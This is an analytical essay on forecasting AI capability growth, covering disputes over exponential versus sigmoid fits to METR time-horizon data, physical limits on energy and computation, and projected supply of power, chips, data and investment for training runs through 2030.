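In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that the data support a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth has been slowing since then. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, corresponding to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

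They measure error by squaring it, which gives most of the weight to the newest models. METR estimated a time horizon of 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 30 times as long. If a curve misses both by 20%, the error is about one minute for GPT-4 and 32 minutes for the newer model. Squaring makes the second miss count 900 times as much as the first. The two would count equally if the errors were measured in logarithms.

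A curve can therefore be badly wrong about the early models with almost no effect on how well it fits overall. The paper's main results do not include the height of the plateau, but a logistic curve's ceiling is always twice its value at the inflection point. Of the 15 models, the two released closest to that point were OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July. On the version of the suite that Ge and colleagues used, METR put them at 94 and 109 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must be around 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. A logistic curve with that ceiling and inflection date that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes within about 16 minutes of the other leading models of 2025. It also puts GPT-4 at about ten seconds, which is some 30 times too low but only about five minutes off.

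It is better to fit the logarithm of the time horizon than the horizon in raw minutes, because METR's uncertainty is proportional to the horizon. On the revised suite, the interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. Both intervals extend about a factor of two above and below the estimate. A fit in raw minutes heavily penalizes a 30-minute miss on Opus 4.5, although METR cannot measure that model's horizon to within an hour. Forecasters who care most about recent progress can start the fit from a later year and still use logarithms.

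The comparison also favored the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues had chosen its parameters to minimize the error in minutes, while METR had fitted its exponential to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this means the two curves are not directly comparable. They also tested a more complex model of their own, which had an error of 204, but they call its comparison with METR's exponential "not rigorous" because their model has more parameters.

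Later models have gone far beyond the fitted plateau. Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had an estimate of 289 minutes on the same version of the suite, though its interval included the plateau of about 200. The estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are about 720 minutes and at least 960, but they come from the revised suite, which gives some models longer horizons. Raising the plateau by 55%, as much as METR raised its estimate for GPT-5, would put it at 310 minutes, still slightly below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

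### Several sigmoids in succession

Ge and colleagues rest their case on a more complex model than the single sigmoid. It multiplies the ability of the underlying language model by the gain from training it to reason step by step before it answers, and each follows its own logistic curve. In their fit, the underlying ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the gain from reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026. If nothing replaces reasoning as a source of progress, overall growth then levels off.

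This is a version of the argument that a long exponential can consist of successive S-curves, and it explains why a forecaster in 2024 could have wrongly predicted a plateau. It is also harder to refute, because the model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. A high value in February therefore does not rule out the predicted slowdown.

Opus 4.6's time horizon counts against the projected level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. At METR's long-run growth rate, that would have risen to only five or six hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February 2026, and at more than seven even on the private tasks alone.

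The mathematics behind the model also implies that doubling times should lengthen, but METR's have so far become shorter. Ge and colleagues prove that doubling times lengthen when several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. At first all the components grow exponentially and their growth rates add up. Each time one levels off, the total growth rate drops, so doublings take longer and longer until the last component flattens. The fitted model can accommodate METR's shorter doubling times because reasoning starts to contribute only with the first reasoning models in late 2024. But modelers need knowledge of the technology to include a late component that speeds up growth, and the theorem does not predict when the next one will arrive.

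Ge and colleagues accept this. They say the data alone cannot settle the matter, that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that the open question is whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning. Their stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the failure of one fitted ceiling does not make those forecasts more reliable.

### Curves that fit equally well

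A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data supports the point about fragility and avoids the problem of raw minutes. It uses the passes and failures on each task to estimate task difficulty, model ability and the trend in ability together. It fits four trends, which are an ordinary exponential, two curves that allow growth to accelerate and one that levels off. With models up to December 2025, all four predict the task results almost equally well, but their forecasts differ enormously. The accelerating curves reach very long horizons first, and the leveling curve almost never reaches even a month.

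Including older models, going back to 2019, did not make it possible to distinguish the four shapes, although it introduced a visible bend that no single smooth trend fitted well. In a Bayesian analysis, the forecaster states in advance how plausible each shape is. When the data do not distinguish the shapes, the forecast depends largely on that initial judgment.

The reanalysis also found that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. This variation has little effect on the 50% horizon, but it makes the 80% horizon ambiguous. For one leading model of late 2025, the 80% horizon was around 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about five minutes for a task picked at random, while METR's own method gave 42 minutes. These gaps mostly affect the level of the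 curve, so they shift the date it reaches a distant threshold much less than a change in its shape does.

As with the sigmoid, an earlier dispute over a hyperbola depended on the choice of error measure. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, an analyst reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's data much better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 compared with 1.29. But he had fitted the hyperbola to the raw time horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then judged both by their error on the raw values.

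A second analyst repeated the comparison, this time fitting both curves to raw values. The exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half that of the hyperbola. When he fitted both curves to logarithms, the exponential again fit better. The first analyst agreed he had made a mistake and corrected his post.

This removed the evidence for a hyperbola but did not establish that growth is exponential. The second analyst also tried a double exponential, which accelerates but never becomes infinite, and could barely distinguish it from the exponential by eye. An S-shaped curve had a lower error than either, though it had more parameters to adjust. The three curves gave very different forecasts.

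### What later measurements add

Some extrapolations have turned out too low. In a related series, researchers measured the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Their median forecast, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028. But this task suite, like METR's, is now almost too easy to give a precise value.

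Whether growth appears to have sped up also depends on whether the data include unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on access to the company's internal work, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The commentary acknowledges that data from public models alone could still show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Including the internal models makes the slope look steeper. METR's estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks, so it does not translate directly into a doubling time for horizons.

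Critics reply that all such series overstate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can score. It compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's records of its own research. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

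OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's success formula to these four rates, with each group of tasks represented by its middle length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This horizon doubled roughly every five months, from a much lower level than METR's.

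The same calculation gives an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the success curve and left the point where it crosses 80% almost unchanged. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Still, the critics and those who see rapid growth could both be right about OpenAI's agents, depending on how reliable an agent has to be before its work counts.

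## Calculating physical ceilings on energy and computation

Forecasters cannot tell from past capability where growth will stop, but physics limits the energy and computation that AI can use. If they assume a growth rate, they can estimate when AI would reach either limit. That date depends far more on the assumed rate than on the size of the limit.

### The time to a ceiling

Suppose the world uses an amount of energy D this year, and its use grows exponentially at rate r. After t years it will use D·e^(rt) a year. To find when that reaches a limit L, set the two equal, divide by D and take logarithms:

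t = ln(L/D) / r

Halving the growth rate r doubles the time t to reach the limit. Doubling the limit L adds only one doubling time, ln 2 / r. Doubling t by raising the limit would require squaring the ratio L/D, so a limit at 8,600 times present use would have to rise to about 74 million times present use.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) apply this formula to world energy use, which they put at 633 exajoules (EJ) a year. An exajoule is a billion billion joules, and the world uses one about every 14 hours. The table shows how many years it takes growing demand to reach each of their limits. For deuterium, the form of hydrogen that would fuel fusion reactors, they use Bartlett's formula for a stock.

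| Limit | Size relative to present use | 1% growth | 3% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600 times | 907 | 302 | 60 |
| Waste heat that brings Earth's surface to 100 °C | 22,000 times | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| Deuterium in the oceans | 25 billion years' supply | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's whole output | 19 trillion times | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |

The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much light as Earth intercepts, but capturing all of it would allow only another 143 years of growth at 15% a year. Colonizing other stars would add even less time. For energy use to keep growing at rate r, the volume of space that settlers occupy would also have to grow at rate r, and its radius at r/3. At 15% growth, the frontier would have to move at the speed of light once it was 20 light-years away, which would happen after about 237 years.

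### Testing the 67-year figure

Nachtrieb and Smith claim that waste heat would boil the planet in 67 years if energy use grew at AI's rate of 15% a year. They take that rate from International Energy Agency figures for the world's data centers over the past five years. They treat all data center demand as AI, although data centers also run email, video and ordinary business software. They then apply the rate to all 633 EJ of the world's energy use, as if energy use by cars, steelworks and home heating were growing equally fast.

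Data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.5 EJ. If their use grew 15% a year, it would take ln(633/1.5)/0.15, or about 40 years, to reach the world's present energy use of 633 EJ. Adding this to the 67 years puts the limit about 107 years away. The estimate also depends on the period used to measure growth. Since 2015 the growth rate has averaged 12.7%, which would put the limit about 126 years away.

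An error in the limit itself changes the projected date much less. The figure of 22,000 implies a starting temperature of about −18 °C, which is what Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual average of about 15 °C halves the heat needed to reach boiling point, but brings the date forward by less than five years.

Nachtrieb and Smith also ran a simulation in which AI's energy demand grows at 15% a year and all other demand at 2%. Solar panels then cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and the deuterium runs out in about 2200. Applying 15% growth to all energy use from 2024 would give 2084 and 2171, while starting AI at 1.5 EJ gives roughly 2125 and 2211. The simulation therefore puts both limits later than the method behind the 67 years does.

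In the year the deuterium ran out, people would be using about 170,000 times as much energy as it takes to bring the Earth's surface to boiling point. Growth on Earth would stop long before then because the planet couldn't shed heat fast enough.

Nachtrieb is at MIT's Sloan business school and Smith is at Blue Origin, a rocket company. They call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy demand keeps growing, a step Blue Origin would stand to gain from. They also list reasons demand might slow first, including higher electricity prices and more efficient chips. The times in their table are calculated for constant growth, so none of these reasons affects them.

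### Waste heat below boiling point

Waste heat from growing energy use would endanger people long before it boiled the oceans. Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases added by people trap about 2.7 watts per square meter, so waste heat is a negligible cause of warming today.

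Balbi and Lingam calculate the temperature at which the Earth radiates as much energy as it receives. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so extra heat Q warms a planet from temperature T by

ΔT = T·[(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

In the formula, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square meter, and A is the share of it that the planet reflects, about 0.3. In a check against a published climate simulation for industrial regions in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

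By this formula, waste heat would have to rise about 250-fold to warm the Earth by 3 °C, and about 10,800-fold to bring the surface to boiling point. The second limit is 43 times the first, but waste heat growing at 3% a year would reach the first in 184 years and the second in 310. A forecaster can therefore estimate the date to within a factor of two without deciding how much warming is intolerable.

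Solar power adds less heat, because sunlight would warm the planet anyway, but panels still add some by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. If the planet reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels only 10%, each watt of power adds at least 0.22 watts of heat. Real panels add more because they convert only part of the light they absorb. At the first limit in the table, where people capture all the sunlight that reaches Earth and reflect none of it, the same formula gives about 27 °C of warming.

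In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Murphy projects that energy use will grow 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, energy use would reach the sunlight limit and heat the Earth to boiling point in just over 400 years. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, replace boiling point with the onset of a runaway greenhouse effect, in which a warming planet loses the ability to cool itself. Climate models predict this onset at 10% to 21% more sunlight than today, and using it as the limit shortens Murphy's estimate to about 300 years.

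Abbot and Malani's larger objection concerns the growth rate. Between 1965 and 2020, income per person grew by 1.73% a year and population by 1.54%, while output per unit of energy rose by 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by about 2.07% a year. If the population stopped growing and the other two trends continued, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year, which would postpone the limit by about a thousand years. If income per person also slowed to 1.2% a year, energy use would stop growing altogether. In their fuller model, waste heat halts growth within a few hundred years or never, depending on assumptions that all seem plausible.

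They add that people could avoid the problem by moving power generation or heavy industry into space. Waste heat therefore sets a ceiling on the economy only while it stays on the Earth's surface.

### The energy cost of a computation

Computers need a minimum amount of energy to erase information. Erasing a bit that could be 0 or 1 leaves it with a single known value, so the computer loses information. By the second law of thermodynamics, it must then release at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is Landauer's principle. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

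Real chips need far more. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far the present technology, known as CMOS, could improve. They add two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (energy to charge a wire × wires charged)

A transistor that operated at Landauer's minimum would make constant errors, and reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Multiplying two four-bit numbers switches at least 30 transistors, and perhaps 3,000 once the control circuits are included. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from such ranges. Switching alone would allow about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule, but including the energy used by wires lowers their central estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵.

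That is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, after adjusting for the precision of the numbers. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in each direction, so the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips. At that rate, chips would reach a 207-fold gain in about 2043, 21 years after the H100, with a plausible range from the late 2030s to the late 2040s. This ceiling is much closer than any of the ceilings on energy.

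A limit on energy efficiency would also set a minimum price for computing. Running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity, a tenth of what the chip cost in 2023. If chips keep getting cheaper after their efficiency stops improving, electricity will eventually make up most of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1 billion of electricity would power about 10³¹ 16-bit operations at the estimated maximum efficiency, compared with 5 × 10²⁸ on H100s.

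The ceiling applies to chips that work like today's CMOS chips. Ho and colleagues exclude analog circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, optical connections, and reversible computing. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits, so Landauer's minimum does not apply to it, but it is very hard to build. Any of these technologies could get around the CMOS limit, as jet engines got around the limit on propellers.

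### Combining hardware and software

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) extends the calculation to everything that raises effective compute. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the paper a rough research note and gives its estimates in factors of ten.

| Source of growth | Room for growth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
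| More efficient chips, present technology | 10² | The estimate by Ho and colleagues |
| More efficient chips, close to Landauer's minimum | 10⁶ | About ten erased bits per operation |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 10⁵ | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | 10¹⁴ | A further billionfold increase in energy |
| Better software | 10¹² | Comparison with human learning |

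The best chips, running on energy collected on Earth, would allow 10¹¹ times today's AI computation. Better software would raise effective compute to 10²³ times today's level, and using the Sun's entire energy output would raise it to 10³² times.

AI computing power could reach even these enormous limits within decades if it grew at rates typical of computing rather than energy. If the world's AI computing power doubled every six months, it would reach the limit set by present chip technology and energy from Earth in about 12 years. Chips close to Landauer's minimum would extend that to 18 years, and capturing the Sun's entire output would extend it to 33, which is still within the careers of people working on AI today.

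The hardware limits rest on physical laws and measured quantities, but no law of physics determines any step of the software estimate, which makes it much weaker. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and that a model two generations after GPT-4 would need 10²⁹, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of five factors of ten. It then adds four to ten more, because people spend little time in focused study and evolution had to build brains from living cells. The 12 in the table is the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 15.

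### Two readings of the same limits

In *This Can't Go On*, the philanthropy executive and writer Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known argument that physical limits prove present growth is temporary. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode and then hit its limits, or end in collapse. Explosive growth would reach those limits sooner, since an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years.

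In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds to the objection that value can grow without more matter because people can keep inventing better uses for the same atoms. As a deliberately extravagant case, he supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world's yearly output, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person who enjoys a full year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach that level in 9,150 years and then have to keep growing. He grants that this is not a mathematical proof, but asks why anyone would expect a trend that is a few centuries old to last another ten thousand years.

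Murphy makes a similar argument about energy. He says his 400-year projection illustrates how absurd blind extrapolation is, and points out that growth in energy use has already slowed over the past 50 years.

The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, accepts that energy use cannot grow exponentially forever but denies that this matters to economics, because economists mean a few decades when they speak of long-run growth. In his view, a limit 400 years away is no use for forecasting the next hundred. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, likewise find that arguments from physical limits fail to show how much growth could accelerate before reaching those limits.

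Karnofsky and Murphy show that a growth rate cannot last, while Smith asks whether it must change within a period that people plan for, so both readings can be right. At 2% or 3% growth, the formula implies that energy use on Earth would reach its ceiling in centuries, which is a short time in human history but far longer than any government plans for. A ceiling that distant is no reason to lower a forecast for the next few decades, or to expect steady growth until it is reached.

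Smith's reply is weaker for computing. If AI's computing power doubled every six months, it would outgrow the energy that people can collect on Earth by the late 2030s with today's chips, and by the mid-2040s with chips close to Landauer's minimum. Anyone forecasting that this rate will continue to 2050 would therefore have to assume large amounts of energy from space. Shorter-term forecasts depend on how much power and how many chips companies can obtain by 2030, which is far less than physics would allow.

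### From computation to capability

A ceiling on energy limits the number of computations, but not how much each one achieves. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. On H100s, that many operations would use about 200 megawatt-hours of electricity, costing about $20,000. If the figure is even roughly right, machines learn less efficiently than people because developers don't know which 10²⁴ operations to perform, not because they lack energy.

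Better software can therefore raise capability even if hardware doesn't improve. Software has limits too, since a fixed amount of hardware can run only a finite number of distinct programs, but nobody knows how capable the best of those programs would be. A forecaster also needs a rule linking effective compute to time horizons in order to turn a limit on the first into a limit on the second, and physics doesn't provide one.

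Murphy and Smith have the same disagreement about output. Murphy argues that if energy supplies stopped growing while the economy continued to grow, energy would shrink to a negligible share of spending, which he considers impossible for a scarce necessity. Smith answers that air is also finite and necessary, yet costs nothing. The comparison is poor because there is more air than anyone wants, while people would compete for every unit of a capped energy supply. Murphy in effect assumes that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is below 1, so that a ceiling on energy also caps output, but this assumption cannot be tested with the formula for the ceiling.

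Capability could also stop rising well below the physical limits. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation might slow progress long before it reaches them. Some tasks depend on information that no amount of computation can supply, such as the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

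## Projecting the supply of power, chips, data and money

Physics would allow AI computation to grow for decades, but growth over the next few years depends on whether companies can obtain enough electricity, chips, training data and money. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024 by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run those supplies would allow. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would lead to runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

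### Four limits on a training run

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that power, chip production, data and communication delay would each allow in 2030. For power and chips, it projected the total supply and multiplied it by the share that one developer could devote to a single run. It converted this share into operations using the expected efficiency of the hardware and assuming a run of two to nine months. All four factors constrain every run, so the smallest estimate sets the limit. Because most of the inputs were uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values for them from plausible ranges.

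In the table, an H100 equivalent is computing hardware that matches one Nvidia H100 chip, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Constraint | Supply available for the run | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from sites across the US | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
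| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | n/a | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from about 40 GW of US data center capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI, growing 8% a year, would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get 8 GW, which is more than the 6 GW that Epoch AI thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need.

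The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to their growth rates. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, about 12 GW would be left for AI. With 20% growth, about 60 GW would be left.

The chip shortages in 2024 were in high-bandwidth memory and in packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Factories had plenty of capacity for the processors. Two million H100s, roughly the projected output for 2024, would take only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, which makes them. Epoch AI expected output of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

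The data limit follows from a rule of thumb for training language models. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), and a fixed compute budget gives the best results with about 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens and N = D/20 parameters, compute is C = 6·N·D = 0.3·D². Four times as much compute therefore needs twice as much data. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

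Images, video and audio add more data, but nobody knows how much text an image is equivalent to for training. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, a 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in compute. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. If such data worked as well as human text, it could remove the data limit while roughly doubling the compute needed.

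Communication delay matters because a model processes its data in batches, one after another, and the chips have to exchange results as each batch passes through the model's layers in sequence. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they bring little further gain.

Power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. With all the constraints combined, the projection was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, exactly what the fourfold trend would reach, which left little margin. The low end of the power range is a tenth of that and would end the trend about 20 months early.

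### Estimates from 2025

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, extends the trends again and arrives at about 10²⁹ FLOP. This is half the figure in the 2024 study, a difference of only six months' growth. The report projects that such a run would need about 10 GW, compared with 6 GW for the larger run in the earlier study.

One difference between the two is the length of training. The 2024 study expected runs to become three times as long by 2030, which would spread the same computation over more time and reduce the power needed at any one time. But a very long run finishes with outdated chips and algorithms. According to Epoch AI, runs longer than about nine months are not economical, and leading developers would reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once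 runs stop getting longer, developers would need to add chips faster to keep up the same growth.

Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) allow for this in *Scaling Intelligence*, which forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. They divide the growth of compute by the growth of energy efficiency and of run length. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 each year, efficiency by 1.4 and run length by 1.15, power demand grows by a factor of 2.8. This is a forecast of demand, and they did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. They doubt that the upper end is feasible, but they consider more than 50 GW of AI capacity plausible in the US by 2030, well above the 30 GW in the 2024 study.

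### Supply in late 2026

The largest AI data center by power in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 was second at 946 megawatts, though Epoch AI's *Our latest work* ranks it first by computing capacity. Sites have therefore reached the low end of the 2024 power range for a single campus four years early.

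The high end is further away. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. That is less than half of what the 2024 study required for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such a run would need several sites working together or a site that nobody has started to build. Building a new site is still possible, because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

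Electricity grids expand more slowly. In 2024, new US power plants waited an average of about five years for a connection, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete. A data center can therefore be ready long before the new power plants meant to supply it. *AI in 2030* suggests solar panels with batteries, or off-grid gas plants, as faster alternatives.

Chip production has met the 2024 study's assumptions. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The 2024 study expected new chips to get 44% faster each year, so this growth implies about 74% more chips of a given size each year, in the upper half of the study's expected range. Memory and packaging output must have grown enough to allow this, although demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

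In 2025, a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, which was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. If the computing power used in leading runs grew fourfold a year, that share would reach 26% around the end of 2029. This is the 2024 study's central assumption for the share available to a single run. From then on, training compute could grow only as fast as the stock of chips, unless runs became longer or one developer obtained a larger share.

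The assumption that a company could put 80% of its computing power into one run now looks too generous, because it allowed for serving users but not for experiments. Epoch AI and EPRI found that AI power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models). If one run gets a third of a company's computing power instead of 80%, the 30 GW in the 2024 study would support a run of only 3.3 GW. The newer estimate of 50 GW would raise that to 5.5 GW, so the two corrections partly cancel out.

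### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

A supply projection shows how large a training run could be, but a developer may choose a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably made that choice with GPT-5. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times the compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data) to continue that pattern.

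OpenAI instead put more effort into post-training, which builds skills such as reasoning on top of the pre-trained model. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods allowed a developer to cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, the cost of training a model falls from $202 million to $22 million. Applying the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could spare.

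Epoch AI expects the break to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to matching it in about eight months, and further growth would then require larger total budgets. OpenAI's spending on all research compute was also projected to rise, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The best model need not come from the largest training run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. A forecaster who extrapolates from the largest runs may therefore predict the supply of compute correctly but misjudge how much the leading models use.

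### How the growth rate moves the date

If the largest training run in mid-2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires a 400-fold increase. That takes ln(400)/ln(g) years if compute grows g-fold a year. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 at possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the table includes that starting point too.

| Growth per year | Date from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Date from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
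|---|---|---|
| 5 times | early 2029 | mid-2029 |
| 4 times | late 2029 | early 2030 |
| 3 times | late 2030 | mid-2031 |
| 2 times | early 2034 | late 2034 |

Changing the starting point shifts the date by less than a year, while changing annual growth from fourfold to twofold shifts it by more than four years. So far, hardware has kept close to the fourfold path. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with the 400,000 to 500,000 chips planned for 2026, could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would reach a little over 3 × 10²⁷ in November 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year.

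### How long spending can keep rising

The 2024 study did not address whether anyone would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Since then, spending has risen quickly. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had capital expenditures of $413 billion in 2025, up 84% from 2024. After the companies reported first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital expenditures for 2026 at about $725 billion, up 77% from 2025.

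The four companies' spending cannot keep growing at 77% a year. World output is about $120 trillion a year, or 165 times their planned spending. At 77% growth, their spending would pass 5% of present world output in less than four years and equal all of it in ln(165)/ln(1.77), or about nine, years. At 20% growth, it would take 28 years to equal present world output.

Much slower growth in spending would still pay for a large expansion. Quartz cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that companies will need to invest $5.2 trillion in data centers by 2030. If the four companies spent all of that between 2026 and 2030, their spending would need to grow by only about 18% a year.

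If spending grows more slowly, so does the amount of computing power bought each year. Performance per dollar of AI chips has improved about 1.3-fold a year, so a 77% increase in spending buys about 2.3 times as much computing power as the year before, while an 18% increase buys 1.5 times as much. If spending stopped rising, the computing power bought each year would double every 2.6 years, compared with about every ten months if spending grew 77% a year.

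Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect a slowdown even if investors stay optimistic. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will probably fund smaller steps and wait to see what each one earns. But larger steps take longer to build:

| What the developer needs | Typical investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
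| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay. That would move a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The argument is weaker if builders can work faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

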